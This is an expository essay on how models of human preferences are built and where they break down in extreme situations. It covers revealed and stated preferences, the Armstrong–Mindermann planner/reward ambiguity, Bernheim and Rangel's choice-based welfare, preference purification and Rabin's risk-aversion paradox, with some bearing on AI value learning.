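# Where models of human preferences hold, and where they fail in extreme situations

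## What is a model of someone's preferences, and where does it hold?

A preference model attributes preferences to a person based on what they choose, say or feel. People build these models when they have to make decisions that affect others they can't simply ask. Economists use them to estimate what a new road is worth to drivers, and doctors use them to make decisions for unconscious patients. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary life, but the decisions sometimes involve extreme situations. A model that works well for taxi rides may fail for someone who faces death or an outcome that nobody has yet experienced.

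The value people place on an hour of their time can be inferred from the choices they make. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, estimated it from two field experiments that the ridesharing company Lyft ran in 13 American cities. Customers who opened the app saw a price and an expected wait, then chose whether to request the ride. Lyft varied both at random. Some customers saw the ordinary market wait, and others saw a wait longer by at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds. Across 14.8 million sessions, a 1% longer wait cut requests by about 0.043% and a 1% higher price cut them by about 0.59%, so a 1% longer wait deterred as many riders as a price rise of about 0.07%. To illustrate with round figures, on a $13 ride with a three-minute wait, an extra 1.8 seconds would deter as many riders as just under one extra cent, which comes to roughly $19 an hour.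 The paper's own average is $19.38.

The figure of $19.38 an hour comes from a model of riders, and no rider ever stated it. Applying a model to situations outside the range of the data behind it is called extrapolation. For example, ten years contain 87,600 hours, which at $19.38 each come to about $1.7 million, but the Lyft data give no reason to think that a person would accept that sum for ten years in a cell. Goldszmidt and colleagues urge care even with much smaller extrapolations. They found that the value of an hour rises with the length of the wait and is 50% higher at commuting times than off-peak. They also assume that a minute of waiting for the car counts the same as a minute inside it, and they know of no experiment that tests this.

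### Preferences, utility functions and meta-preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It concerns value rather than fact, it belongs to someone, and it always ranks one thing against another. A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers:

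u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B.

In this simplest form, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 describe the same ranking of three outcomes. The standard method for capturing strength of preference uses lotteries. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C, so if u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) = 0.5.

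The construction needs a ranking that is transitive (whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C) and complete (the person can compare every pair of options), but people often cannot compare every pair. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person cannot say whether she prefers the death of a particular friend or the death of two particular acquaintances. Her preference is incomplete because she neither ranks one option above the other nor ranks them as equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes three assumptions that AI researchers tend to borrow from economics: that people roughly maximise expected utility, that a utility function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values.

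Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to the mind. Many economists still treat their models as descriptions of patterns in choice. Others hold that preferences are states of mind. They point out that people have preferences even where they have no choice, for instance about which lottery prize they win, and that choices also depend on beliefs. The dispute affects what counts as a failure of a model. A model that predicts every choice cannot be wrong about preferences if they are only patterns of choice, but it can still be wrong about what the person values if preferences are states of mind.

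People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker, for example, may want not to want cigarettes. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on how AI systems might learn human values, Charlie Steiner broadens this idea, which he calls meta-preferences, to include how people want others to interpret them. Someone may like dancing and the taste of sugar, and both facts help predict what they do. But they would object to an observer who concluded that they should give up dancing and stay home eating sugar. A model that recorded only the two likings would miss this objection, which is about how the observer weighs one against the other.

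### Four kinds of evidence

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, compares four ways of finding out what a person values. The first is to infer preferences from choices, and economists call these revealed preferences. By the simplest rule, someone who picks X when Y was available ranks X at least as high as Y. Even this rule needs an assumption about what the person was trying to do. When Garry Kasparov played chess against the computer Deep Blue, spectators assumed he was trying to win, but his moves alone were also consistent with desperately wanting to lose and playing excellent chess by accident.

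The second way is to ask people what they prefer. People can state preferences about choices nobody has yet faced, but they may express them badly. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively through choices than through written instructions. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Many participants did not recognise which method served them better and handed their decisions to the less accurate one. The paper leaves to later research cases where stated and revealed preferences truly diverge and the person's real preference may be unclear.

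The third kind of evidence is the regret, surprise or joy that people feel after an event, which shows whether it turned out better or worse than they wanted. The fourth is idealised reflection, which asks what a person would want after thinking properly. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe what someone would want under these conditions, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work it out from their actual preferences and circumstances.

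These procedures are very different, but Armstrong argues that they can be treated as measures of one thing because they roughly agree in everyday situations. For example, a person who regrets a purchase usually complains about it and does not repeat it, so the emotion, the statement and the next choice all indicate the same preference.

Armstrong compares this to a town that has only bright sunshine and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together there, so a resident can tell whether it is a snow day from any one instrument. But the instruments measure four different things, and in the first warm rainstorm the temperature matches a sunny day while the cloud cover matches a snowstorm. The resident then can't say which instrument shows the true weather, because the readings had only ever been used to tell sun from snow. Similarly, Armstrong argues,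 in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation people's choices could conflict with their statements, and their regret and reflection could conflict with both. Whether to follow regret or stated preference is then the wrong question. Choosing between them requires a separate criterion, which in his view means a theory of what human values are.

One objection is that idealised reflection differs from the other three because it is an attempt, under the best conditions anyone can devise, to find out what people value. Its results should therefore track people's values even where the cruder measures disagree. Armstrong replies that the idealised people could also go wrong, through social pressure or slow, unintended changes in themselves. Since we can already describe such failures from outside the procedure, he argues, we cannot use it to define what people value. That seems right, but reflection could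 still be better evidence of what people value than a moment's regret.

Armstrong's second point is that every one of these methods also fails in ordinary life. Some of the Chicago White Sox players in 1919 were trying to lose, so their play misled anyone who inferred their goals from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. By the simple rule that people prefer what they choose, she prefers no fruit to an apple in the first case and an apple to no fruit in the second. What people say in a courtroom or a political debate is a poor guide to what they think. Audiences pay to be frightened by horror films, so their fear is an unreliable sign that they wanted something else.

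People mostly recognise such cases and know, for example, to discount a courtroom speech. But nobody has written down a precise rule for when to disregard a choice or a statement, and people disagree about which cases qualify. Armstrong notes that some economists deny that mental illness exists, while psychiatrists treat it as a plain reason not to take certain choices at face value. One could respond by combining methods that fail in different places. Armstrong accepts this up to a point, but asks what counts as a failure if nobody has said what the methods are meant to measure.

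### Two accounts of a model's limits

Anyone who uses a preference model needs some idea of its domain of validity, the range of situations in which it can be trusted. Steiner describes two ways to think about that range.

Some models come with a stated limit on where they hold. Newtonian mechanics works for cars and for most purposes in the solar system, but the usual advice is not to use it above about a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed it underestimates a moving body's momentum by about 0.5%, and the error grows steeply at higher speeds. Models of preferences can have stated limits too, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives one for its method of valuing reductions in the risk of death. In the worked example in its *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together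 they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The EPA calls this sum the value of a statistical life, and says expressly that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Its regulations typically change people's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year.

An analyst can stop using a model at its stated limit without building a second model, but someone has to find that limit first. Physicists can state one for Newton's equations because relativity, a wider theory, gives the size of the error at every speed. For two centuries before relativity, they used the same equations with no such warning. Nobody has a wider theory of human values that would give the error in a model of riders or patients. The EPA's warning has a weaker basis, which is knowledge of which risks the evidence covers. It marks where the data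 run out, and a model may hold well past that point or fail before it.

The second account compares many models of the same person. A situation is inside the domain of validity if all the reasonable models broadly agree about it, and we should trust them less as they disagree more. For example, one model of a commuter might put a fixed price on each hour of delay, another a price that rises with the length of the delay, and a third might treat any delay that makes her lose her job as a separate kind of loss. The three give nearly the same answer for a delay of four minutes and very different answers for one of four months. This account needs no wider theory, and it allows validity to be a matter of degree, since disagreement usually grows gradually.

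Its weakness is the word "reasonable". Someone has to decide which models count, and a broad enough list would produce disagreement about everything. Agreement can also mislead, because models that all learned from the same everyday behaviour may share a mistake. It is also unclear how to compare a strong preference in one model with a strong preference in another, which Steiner calls an open problem. If two models predict the same behaviour in a situation but disagree about what the person prefers, he places that situation outside the domain.

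The two accounts raise the question of whether any one model of a person's preferences is the true one. If one were, disagreement among models would reflect ignorance, which more evidence could in principle remove. Steiner denies that such a model exists. In *Goodhart*, the closing essay of his series, he also rejects the idea that an indescribably good world lies hidden in the region where models of human preferences disagree. A distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that neither answer has to hold in every case. Some gaps in a person's preferences close in exactly one way once she knows more or thinks harder. Others could close in several ways, with nothing to settle which, and some never close because she cannot compare the options. Looking for an answer that the models missed makes sense only in the first case.

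### Three ways to be extreme

An extreme situation is one that differs greatly from those observed, and it can differ in more than one way. The first is the size of the stakes. The EPA's figure describes people who pay to slightly reduce a small risk of death. A person who will certainly die without an expensive treatment faces the same kind of loss on a much larger scale.

The kind of outcome can also be new. A person asked whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct may have no experience that prepares her to compare them. Her past purchases and travels include no smaller version of this choice to extrapolate from.

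The person may also change. Someone who undergoes a religious conversion may come to want things that her earlier choices gave no hint of, and those choices are then a poor guide to her preferences. But the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can explain even addiction and fashion, once one allows for changes in prices and incomes. If they were right, a good enough model of the earlier person would still fit the later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this strategy can cover every case, and calls it strange to say that only a person's beliefs have changed when the change is sudden and radical.

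A situation can be distant in several of these ways at once without being bad. Armstrong's example is a world without absolute poverty. Such a world would remove pressures that have shaped human choices throughout history and would change the people who grew up in it, so models based on present behaviour might hold there only in part. Armstrong had powerful AI systems in mind, and he argues that people would want such a system to create that world if it could. A rule against going beyond the situations where existing models hold would forbid the system from doing so.

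## Can a model predict what people choose and still be wrong about what they value?

A model of a person has predictive validity in situations where it is right about what the person will choose or say, and preferential validity where it is right about what the person values. (Psychologists use "predictive validity" more narrowly, for a test's correlation with a later outcome.) A tobacco company deciding how many packets to send to a shop needs only predictive validity. A guardian who makes decisions for one of the shop's customers also needs preferential validity, because she uses the model to choose outcomes for him. Steiner claims that we almost always care about the preferential domain, meaning the situations where a model has preferential validity.

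Suppose a man buys a packet of cigarettes every day. On the liking model, he enjoys smoking and thinks it worth the money and the risk. On the compulsion model, he wants to stop but gives in to a craving whenever he passes the shop. Both models predict every purchase, and an analyst could tune them to predict the same fall in purchases when the price rises. But they have opposite implications for how to help him. A friend might give him a packet if she accepts the liking model, or hide the one he has if she accepts the compulsion model.

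### Which disagreements a new choice could settle

The man's purchases don't show which of the two models is right, partly because nobody has yet offered him a choice where their predictions differ. Suppose a doctor offers him a free pill that would permanently end the craving. The liking model predicts that he will refuse it, and the compulsion model predicts that he will take it. This part of the problem is a lack of data, which observing his choice could reduce.

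A defender of either model can adjust it to fit the result, though. If the man takes the pill, a defender of the liking model can add that he also wanted to please his wife, who was in the room. If he refuses it, a defender of the compulsion model can add that the craving also governs his answers to doctors. These adjustments lead to new predictions, which further choices could test. But if both models correctly predicted what he would do in every possible situation and still attributed different desires to him, none of his choices could show which model was right.

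### Four combinations

The difference between the two kinds of validity is easiest to see where nobody doubts what the person wants. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the example of American visitors to Britain. Many are hurt or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Here are four models of such a visitor:

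| Model of the visitor | Right about behaviour? | Right about values? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to cross safely, but looks left out of habit | Yes | Yes |
| Looks left, and does not mind a collision from the right | Yes | No |
| Wants to cross safely, and will therefore look right | No | Yes |
| Does not mind a collision, and will therefore not look at all | No | No |

Anyone who tested these models only by their predictions would keep the one in which the visitor does not mind a collision and discard the one in which the visitor wants to be safe and looks to the right. But the discarded model would be more useful to a city council deciding whether to paint a warning on the kerb. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) mention a similar commercial case in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Some energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, and it is safe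 to assume that customers would rather pay less. But when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, so a model in which they minimise their bills mispredicts their choices even though it is right about what they value.

We can fill in the last column of the table only because we already know what the visitor wants, but what the smoker wants is in dispute.

### The planner and the reward

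Behaviour alone cannot answer it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They give the observer far more than any real observer has, namely complete knowledge of what the person would do in every state of the world. This is the person's policy, π. They then divide the person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A planner and a reward function fit the person together if

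p(R) = π.

The trouble is that many pairs fit. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who pursues his goals well behaves exactly like a person with the opposite goals who always acts against them. For example, if buying cigarettes has a reward of 1 and not buying them has a reward of 0, a man who picks the action with the highest reward buys them. He also buys them if buying has a reward of −1, not buying has a reward of 0, and he picks the action with the lowest reward.

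Every reward function fits every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. If the smoker had such a planner, his behaviour would be consistent with his caring only about opera.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of two milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, is harmless because it leaves the person's ranking unchanged. Different reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but if the person acts optimally, observing them in enough other environments can tell these functions apart. More environments do not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because a wrong reward function paired with an unsuitable planner can match the person's behaviour in all of them.

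They measure how bad this could be by regret, the gap between the best result available under a reward function and the result that someone's actions achieve. Whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out.

### Why preferring simpler models does not help

A natural reply is to choose the simplest model that fits, as scientists regularly do when several theories explain the same data. The hypothesis that a man hates cigarettes but always acts against his own wishes seems needlessly complicated. To test this reply, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

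By that measure, the reversed model is about as simple as the original, because its program differs only by two added minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function.

Some absurd models are simpler than any sensible one. In any pair that fits a person, running the planner on the reward function produces his policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. Adding a few lines to the policy's program gives a model of a man who at each moment wants only to do what he is doing, and who always acts on that want. A few different lines give a model of a man who wants nothing and simply acts as he does. Both models are close to the shortest possible, and neither contains any mistakes or weakness of will.

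A realistic model of how people choose has to include how strongly irrelevant information affects each choice. In one set of experiments, reminding people of the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The model also has to include a judgment about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about how a rational person would choose in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic model.

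The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the realistic model and every other model takes pages of code. The proof covers languages in which operations like reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary programming languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes that no observation can supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and their judgments often agree. Machine learning has a standard one, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes and criticises. It is known as Boltzmann rationality, and it makes the probability of a choice c grow with its expected utility U(c):

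P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

With β at zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows he chooses the best option more reliably. Suppose the smoker has two options each day and buys on 99 days out of 100. With β at 1, the formula implies that buying is better for him than not buying by about 4.6 units of utility. But the same choices also fit a β of −1 and a difference of −4.6, which would mean that buying is worse for him. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is never negative, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data. The formula also excludes the compulsion model, which is plausible. Mistakes in the formula are random noise, so a purchase repeated 99 times can only count as a strong preference.

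### Values about things a person has never considered

So far we have assumed that the observer knows everything the person would do. Real observers see only a small part of what people do, and people care about many outcomes they never get a chance to react to. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He values this, but he has never run away from a scorpion or done anything else that would show it. Statistical comparison with other people works well for recommending music, but it needs precedents, so it can't be used for a catastrophe unlike any before it.

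He proposes inferring such values from other values. We can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom because we know that the stranger wants to stay healthy. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with respect to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not occur. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to someone and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes a vaccine would lower her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine's impact is −10 − (−30) = 20. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 18. Even if she has never thought about vaccines in these terms, an observer who knew only her attitude to flu could work out her attitude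 to the vaccine.

This gives a reason to think that preferential validity can extend beyond the choices anyone has observed. De Font-Reaulx argues that it extends to unprecedented catastrophes, since these would destroy things people are known to care about. The method works less well for an outcome that is new in itself. If no existing value accounts for what is good or bad about it, the observer has to guess r(o) without help from the formula.

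The method also leaves the ambiguity between planner and reward unresolved. Reversing the sign of every basic value reverses every value derived from them, so all the values can have the wrong sign and still be consistent with one another. De Font-Reaulx relies on background information to rule out such readings. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies makes the second explanation more likely, but learning that he hates them also required assumptions.

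De Font-Reaulx ends with a different smoker, who values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health. A model could describe this man's psychology perfectly, including the value he now places on cigarettes, without settling whether to give him what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts.

### Competent preferences

Steiner takes another route, and grades preferences by how well they predict. He calls a preference competent if it is very useful to model the person as an agent who has it. Someone competently prefers two bananas to one if that assumption predicts her actions reliably in many contexts. If her answer depended on the wording of the question, or on whether she read the arguments for or against bananas first, the preference would be incompetent, even if she stated it sincerely. His suggested measure is

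competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If a model saves 400 bits in predicting a year of someone's choices and takes 150 bits to write down, it scores 250. A model of what people want can score high even when they don't get it. In one of Steiner's examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces. We predict the trainers' behavior far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool, even though they got a dirty one.

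If we attribute preferences to people because those preferences predict their behaviour, it seems contradictory to say that a model can be wrong about preferences in a situation where its predictions succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the problem worse, because Steiner's score measures only fit and simplicity, which together cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

Steiner's view has two other elements that help. First, the only models that compete are "agent-shaped" ones, which describe the person as having goals and human limitations. The fact that nobody cures cancer this afternoon, for example, does not show that everyone prefers cancer. A suitable definition of "agent-shaped" would also exclude models in which people infallibly defeat themselves, though Steiner admits that he does not yet have a definition. Second, people have meta-preferences about how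 they are modelled. They do not want the most detailed model possible, since it would imply that they wanted whatever they did, and they classify some of their own behaviour as addiction or bias.

With these additions, a model can predict well and still fail, because Steiner compares it with other models that also predict well. The liking model and the compulsion model might predict a year of the man's purchases, conversations and attempts to quit about equally well. When a friend has to decide whether to hide his cigarettes, both models predict that he will buy more, but they differ on whether he would be better off without them. Steiner, who denies that any one model is the true one, treats that difference as the failure.

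This answer removes the contradiction, but prediction only selects the candidates, and Steiner doubts that a preference useless for prediction could matter much. The choice among them still depends on meta-preferences, which an observer must also infer from words and actions, with the same ambiguity. Steiner accepts that the process has to start somewhere and that its result depends on where it starts. His starting point is therefore a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said would be necessary.

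### Counting only what people choose

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid asking what explains a choice. They argue that choices can guide whoever acts for a person simply because they are that person's choices. A person's choices often conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel look for the part that is consistent.

They describe a decision by the set of available options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the circumstances that may affect what the person does but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the order of a list. The analyst also selects a welfare-relevant domain, the set of decisions from which to take guidance. The unambiguous-choice relation, P\*, is then roughly this:

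x P\* y exactly when, throughout that domain, the person never chooses y if x is available.

Suppose our smoker visits a clinic that offers nicotine patches and tablets. He can also go home with nothing. The clinic has two versions of its form, and these are his choices:

| Options on the form | Patches above tablets | Tablets above patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, tablets | Patches | Tablets |
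| Patches, nothing | Patches | Patches |
| Tablets, nothing | Tablets | Tablets |
| Patches, tablets, nothing | Patches | Tablets |

He always chooses a treatment over nothing when one is available, so patches and tablets both rank above nothing. But his choice between patches and tablets depends on which is listed first on the form, so neither ranks above the other. His ranking is therefore incomplete, and it gives the clinic a reason to offer him treatment but no reason to favour one product. He also isn't indifferent in the ordinary sense. If he were, a one-dollar discount on patches would lead him to choose them, but he might still take whichever product came first.

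The relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. A person offered all three would have to choose one while the option ranked above it was available, which contradicts the definition. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any relation that ranks more options must overrule some choice in the domain.

However, this approach may settle very little. If the man buys cigarettes every evening but asks the shopkeeper every morning to refuse him, it cannot rank smoking against stopping. To rank them, the analyst has to exclude some of his choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this where a person has misunderstood what he was choosing between, and they would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to show the misunderstanding. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's forecasting of rewards whenever the user meets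 cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and follow choices made elsewhere, such as advance commitments. On that basis, the analyst would count the morning request but not the evening purchase, and would therefore choose the compulsion model.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that if an analyst asks the man which of his choices should count, his answer is only another choice, made in its own circumstances. If he answers at breakfast, the analyst still has to decide whether a choice made far from temptation deserves more weight than one made in the moment. Asking him which answer to trust leads to yet another choice, and so on without end.

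Once the analyst has fixed the domain, a model that predicts every choice in it cannot be wrong about welfare as Bernheim and Rangel define it. The only possible error is in selecting the domain, which choices alone do not determine. If a person has never been offered a set of options, Bernheim and Rangel would extrapolate from a model of his behaviour, so their ranking in an extreme situation is only as reliable as that extrapolation.

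### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists try to recover the preferences a person would have acted on without reasoning errors. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. They object that it treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes biases. The inner agent is supposed to have complete and consistent preferences, but nobody explains what mental process would produce them.

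An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty. Students who had to choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were first given the mug and could then sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. The difference in presentation does not seem a good reason to more than double the value of a mug. But that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, which someone would need to know to recover the students' true preferences from their choices.

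Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not determine which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front, just as Joe does. If rationality did require a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and there is no reason to think that Joe already had it.

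The argument is convincing for cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel as taking a similar approach, but the argument is weaker against them because their relation leaves such pairs unranked. The argument also doesn't rule out the compulsion model. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two systems in conflict, but they object to extending that model to everyday inconsistencies.

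*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent who reasons perfectly. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that purification can be understood in terms of the structural kind. This may answer the psychological objection, but it does not establish whether Joe prefers cake or fruit, because either ranking would be consistent.

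Revealed preference theory avoids the difficulty more radically. It treats preferences as only patterns in choice, so there is no hidden preference to find. Critics often object that the theory has to mention beliefs, and therefore mental states, to make sense of any choice. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that beliefs are needed only to describe the options the person is choosing between, and that preferences themselves can still be patterns of behaviour. Another objection is that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers that a theory can explain by unifying many facts, without identifying their causes. *The specter of revealed preference theory* (Beck, 2024) argues that the recent defences all fail.

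Even if revealed preference theory is a sound account of what economists study, the smoker's friend could not use it to decide what to do. The smoker's morning requests and evening purchases are both patterns of choice, and the friend can respect only one of them.

### Do people have one true set of values?

The smoker may simply have two conflicting preferences. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the mechanisms of human motivation, suggested to Steiner that almost everything Steiner says about conflicting models could be said about conflicting preferences. In the usual example, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Byrnes has a preference for saving lives and a preference against killing, and here they conflict. He compares this to describing a mind as a collection of subagents, smaller agents with their own goals.

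Steiner accepts the rewording but thinks the parallel with subagents is limited. An engineer can describe a thermostat with several different models without supposing that it contains several agents. People sometimes behave as if they contain several agents, for instance when they hide sweets from themselves. But nobody settles the trolley case by bargaining with themselves to push the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. Steiner expects a good description of a person to involve thousands of overlapping models, most of them nothing like agents. Byrnes replied that they were mainly asking different questions, his about how motivation works and Steiner's about how an outside observer would model it.

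Byrnes's wording seems more natural for the smoker, who wants a cigarette and also wants to stop. A model that includes only one of these desires is incomplete. But the wording does not cover every conflict between models. An observer also cannot tell from the smoker's behaviour alone whether he likes or hates cigarettes, but that uncertainty is the observer's and does not mean that part of the smoker hates everything he does.

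A realist about values holds that all the disagreements between accurate models are of this kind, because the person has one true set of values. De Font-Reaulx gives a version of this premise. He treats values as psychological facts and defines the value of an outcome by how the person would judge it if they encountered it. Steiner concedes that if realism is correct, one should average over the models, weighting each by its probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not refute realism, since it assumes the person has a reward function and shows only that behaviour cannot reveal it. A realist can hope for evidence from the brain, and de Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies that explain motivation by the brain's calculations of expected value. But someone would still have to decide which brain activity represents what the smoker values and which represents his craving, and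 Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of addiction shows that these may differ.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a position between realism and Steiner's, in which people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need them. If so, someone may have no preference to discover about a choice they have never faced, although the values that will shape that choice are real.

Realism is most plausible when a person judges an outcome the same way however she encounters it. She will not want the scorpion in her bedroom whether she finds it at night or reads about it in advance. But she may judge the mug differently as a buyer than as an owner, and the definition does not specify which judgment is true. An asteroid strike is probably like the scorpion. A drug that permanently changed what she enjoys may be more like the mug, since her judgment of it could depend on whether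 she was asked before or after taking it.

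## Do choices over small stakes tell us about large ones?

Even with money, a preference model that fits choices over small stakes can fail over large ones. Money should be the easiest case, because a large sum consists of the same dollars as a small one. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under economists' standard theory of how people value money, a person who turns down a slightly favourable bet over $10 must also turn down bets that almost anyone would take.

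### Expected utility and risk

Under expected utility theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In the version that Rabin criticised, the outcomes are levels of total wealth. Suppose someone with wealth w can toss a coin to win $11 or lose $10. She compares

½ u(w + 11) + ½ u(w − 10) with u(w).

If every dollar added the same amount of utility, she would take the bet, because it gains her 50 cents on average. The theory explains a refusal by a concave utility function, meaning each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and usually less. The dollars she could lose are then worth more to her than the dollars she could win. This sensibly explains why people insure their houses. Insurance costs more than it pays out on average, but the money matters much more to someone whose house has just burned down.

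### From a $10 bet to a $1,000 bet

If she refuses the coin toss, the possible gain in utility is no larger than the possible loss:

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

The eleven dollars above w are together worth no more to her than the ten dollars below it, so the average dollar of the eleven is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar of the ten. Because her utility function is concave, a dollar at w + 11 is worth no more than the average of the eleven, and a dollar at w − 10 is worth at least the average of the ten. A $21 increase in her wealth, from w − 10 to w + 11, therefore reduces the value of a dollar to her to at most 10/11 of what it was.

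If she would refuse the same bet however rich or poor she was, the value of an extra dollar falls by at least 9% with every $21 she gains. These drops compound, so an extra dollar is worth at most 39% of what it is worth now when she is $210 richer, and at most about 1% when she is about $1,000 richer.

To see what this implies for larger bets, count the value of one more dollar today as 1. The next $21 are worth at most 21 to her, the $21 after that at most 21 × 10/11, and so on. However much she wins, the total cannot exceed

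21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231.

In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth every $21. A loss of $168 covers eight of these steps and costs her at least

21 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 240.

She must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $168 and winning any sum, however large, because no prize is worth more than 231. This calculation is loose, and Rabin's own version reaches the same result with a loss of only $100, as Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*.

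The argument also works with every amount multiplied by ten. Someone who refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, including a billion dollars.

One could object that nobody refuses the $110 bet at every level of wealth, since a billionaire would hardly notice the loss. Rabin therefore gives a weaker version, in which the person refuses the bet only while her wealth is $300,000 or less. Above that level, the calculation assumes only that an extra dollar doesn't become more valuable to her as she gets richer, so a large enough prize could tempt her. But if she had $290,000, she would still refuse an even bet to lose $20,000 or gain $160 billion.

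### Wealth, or changes in wealth?

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, reply that this calculation affects only one of the models within expected utility theory. The theory's axioms govern how a person combines utilities with probabilities, but the theorist has to decide what counts as an outcome. Outcomes can be levels of wealth, but most models of bidding in auctions use gains and losses.

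If she assigns utility to gains and losses, Rabin's argument fails at its first step. She turns down the same bet, a gain of $11 or a loss of $10, whether she has $50,000 or $50,021 in the bank, so we learn nothing new from the second refusal about how she values a gain of $32.

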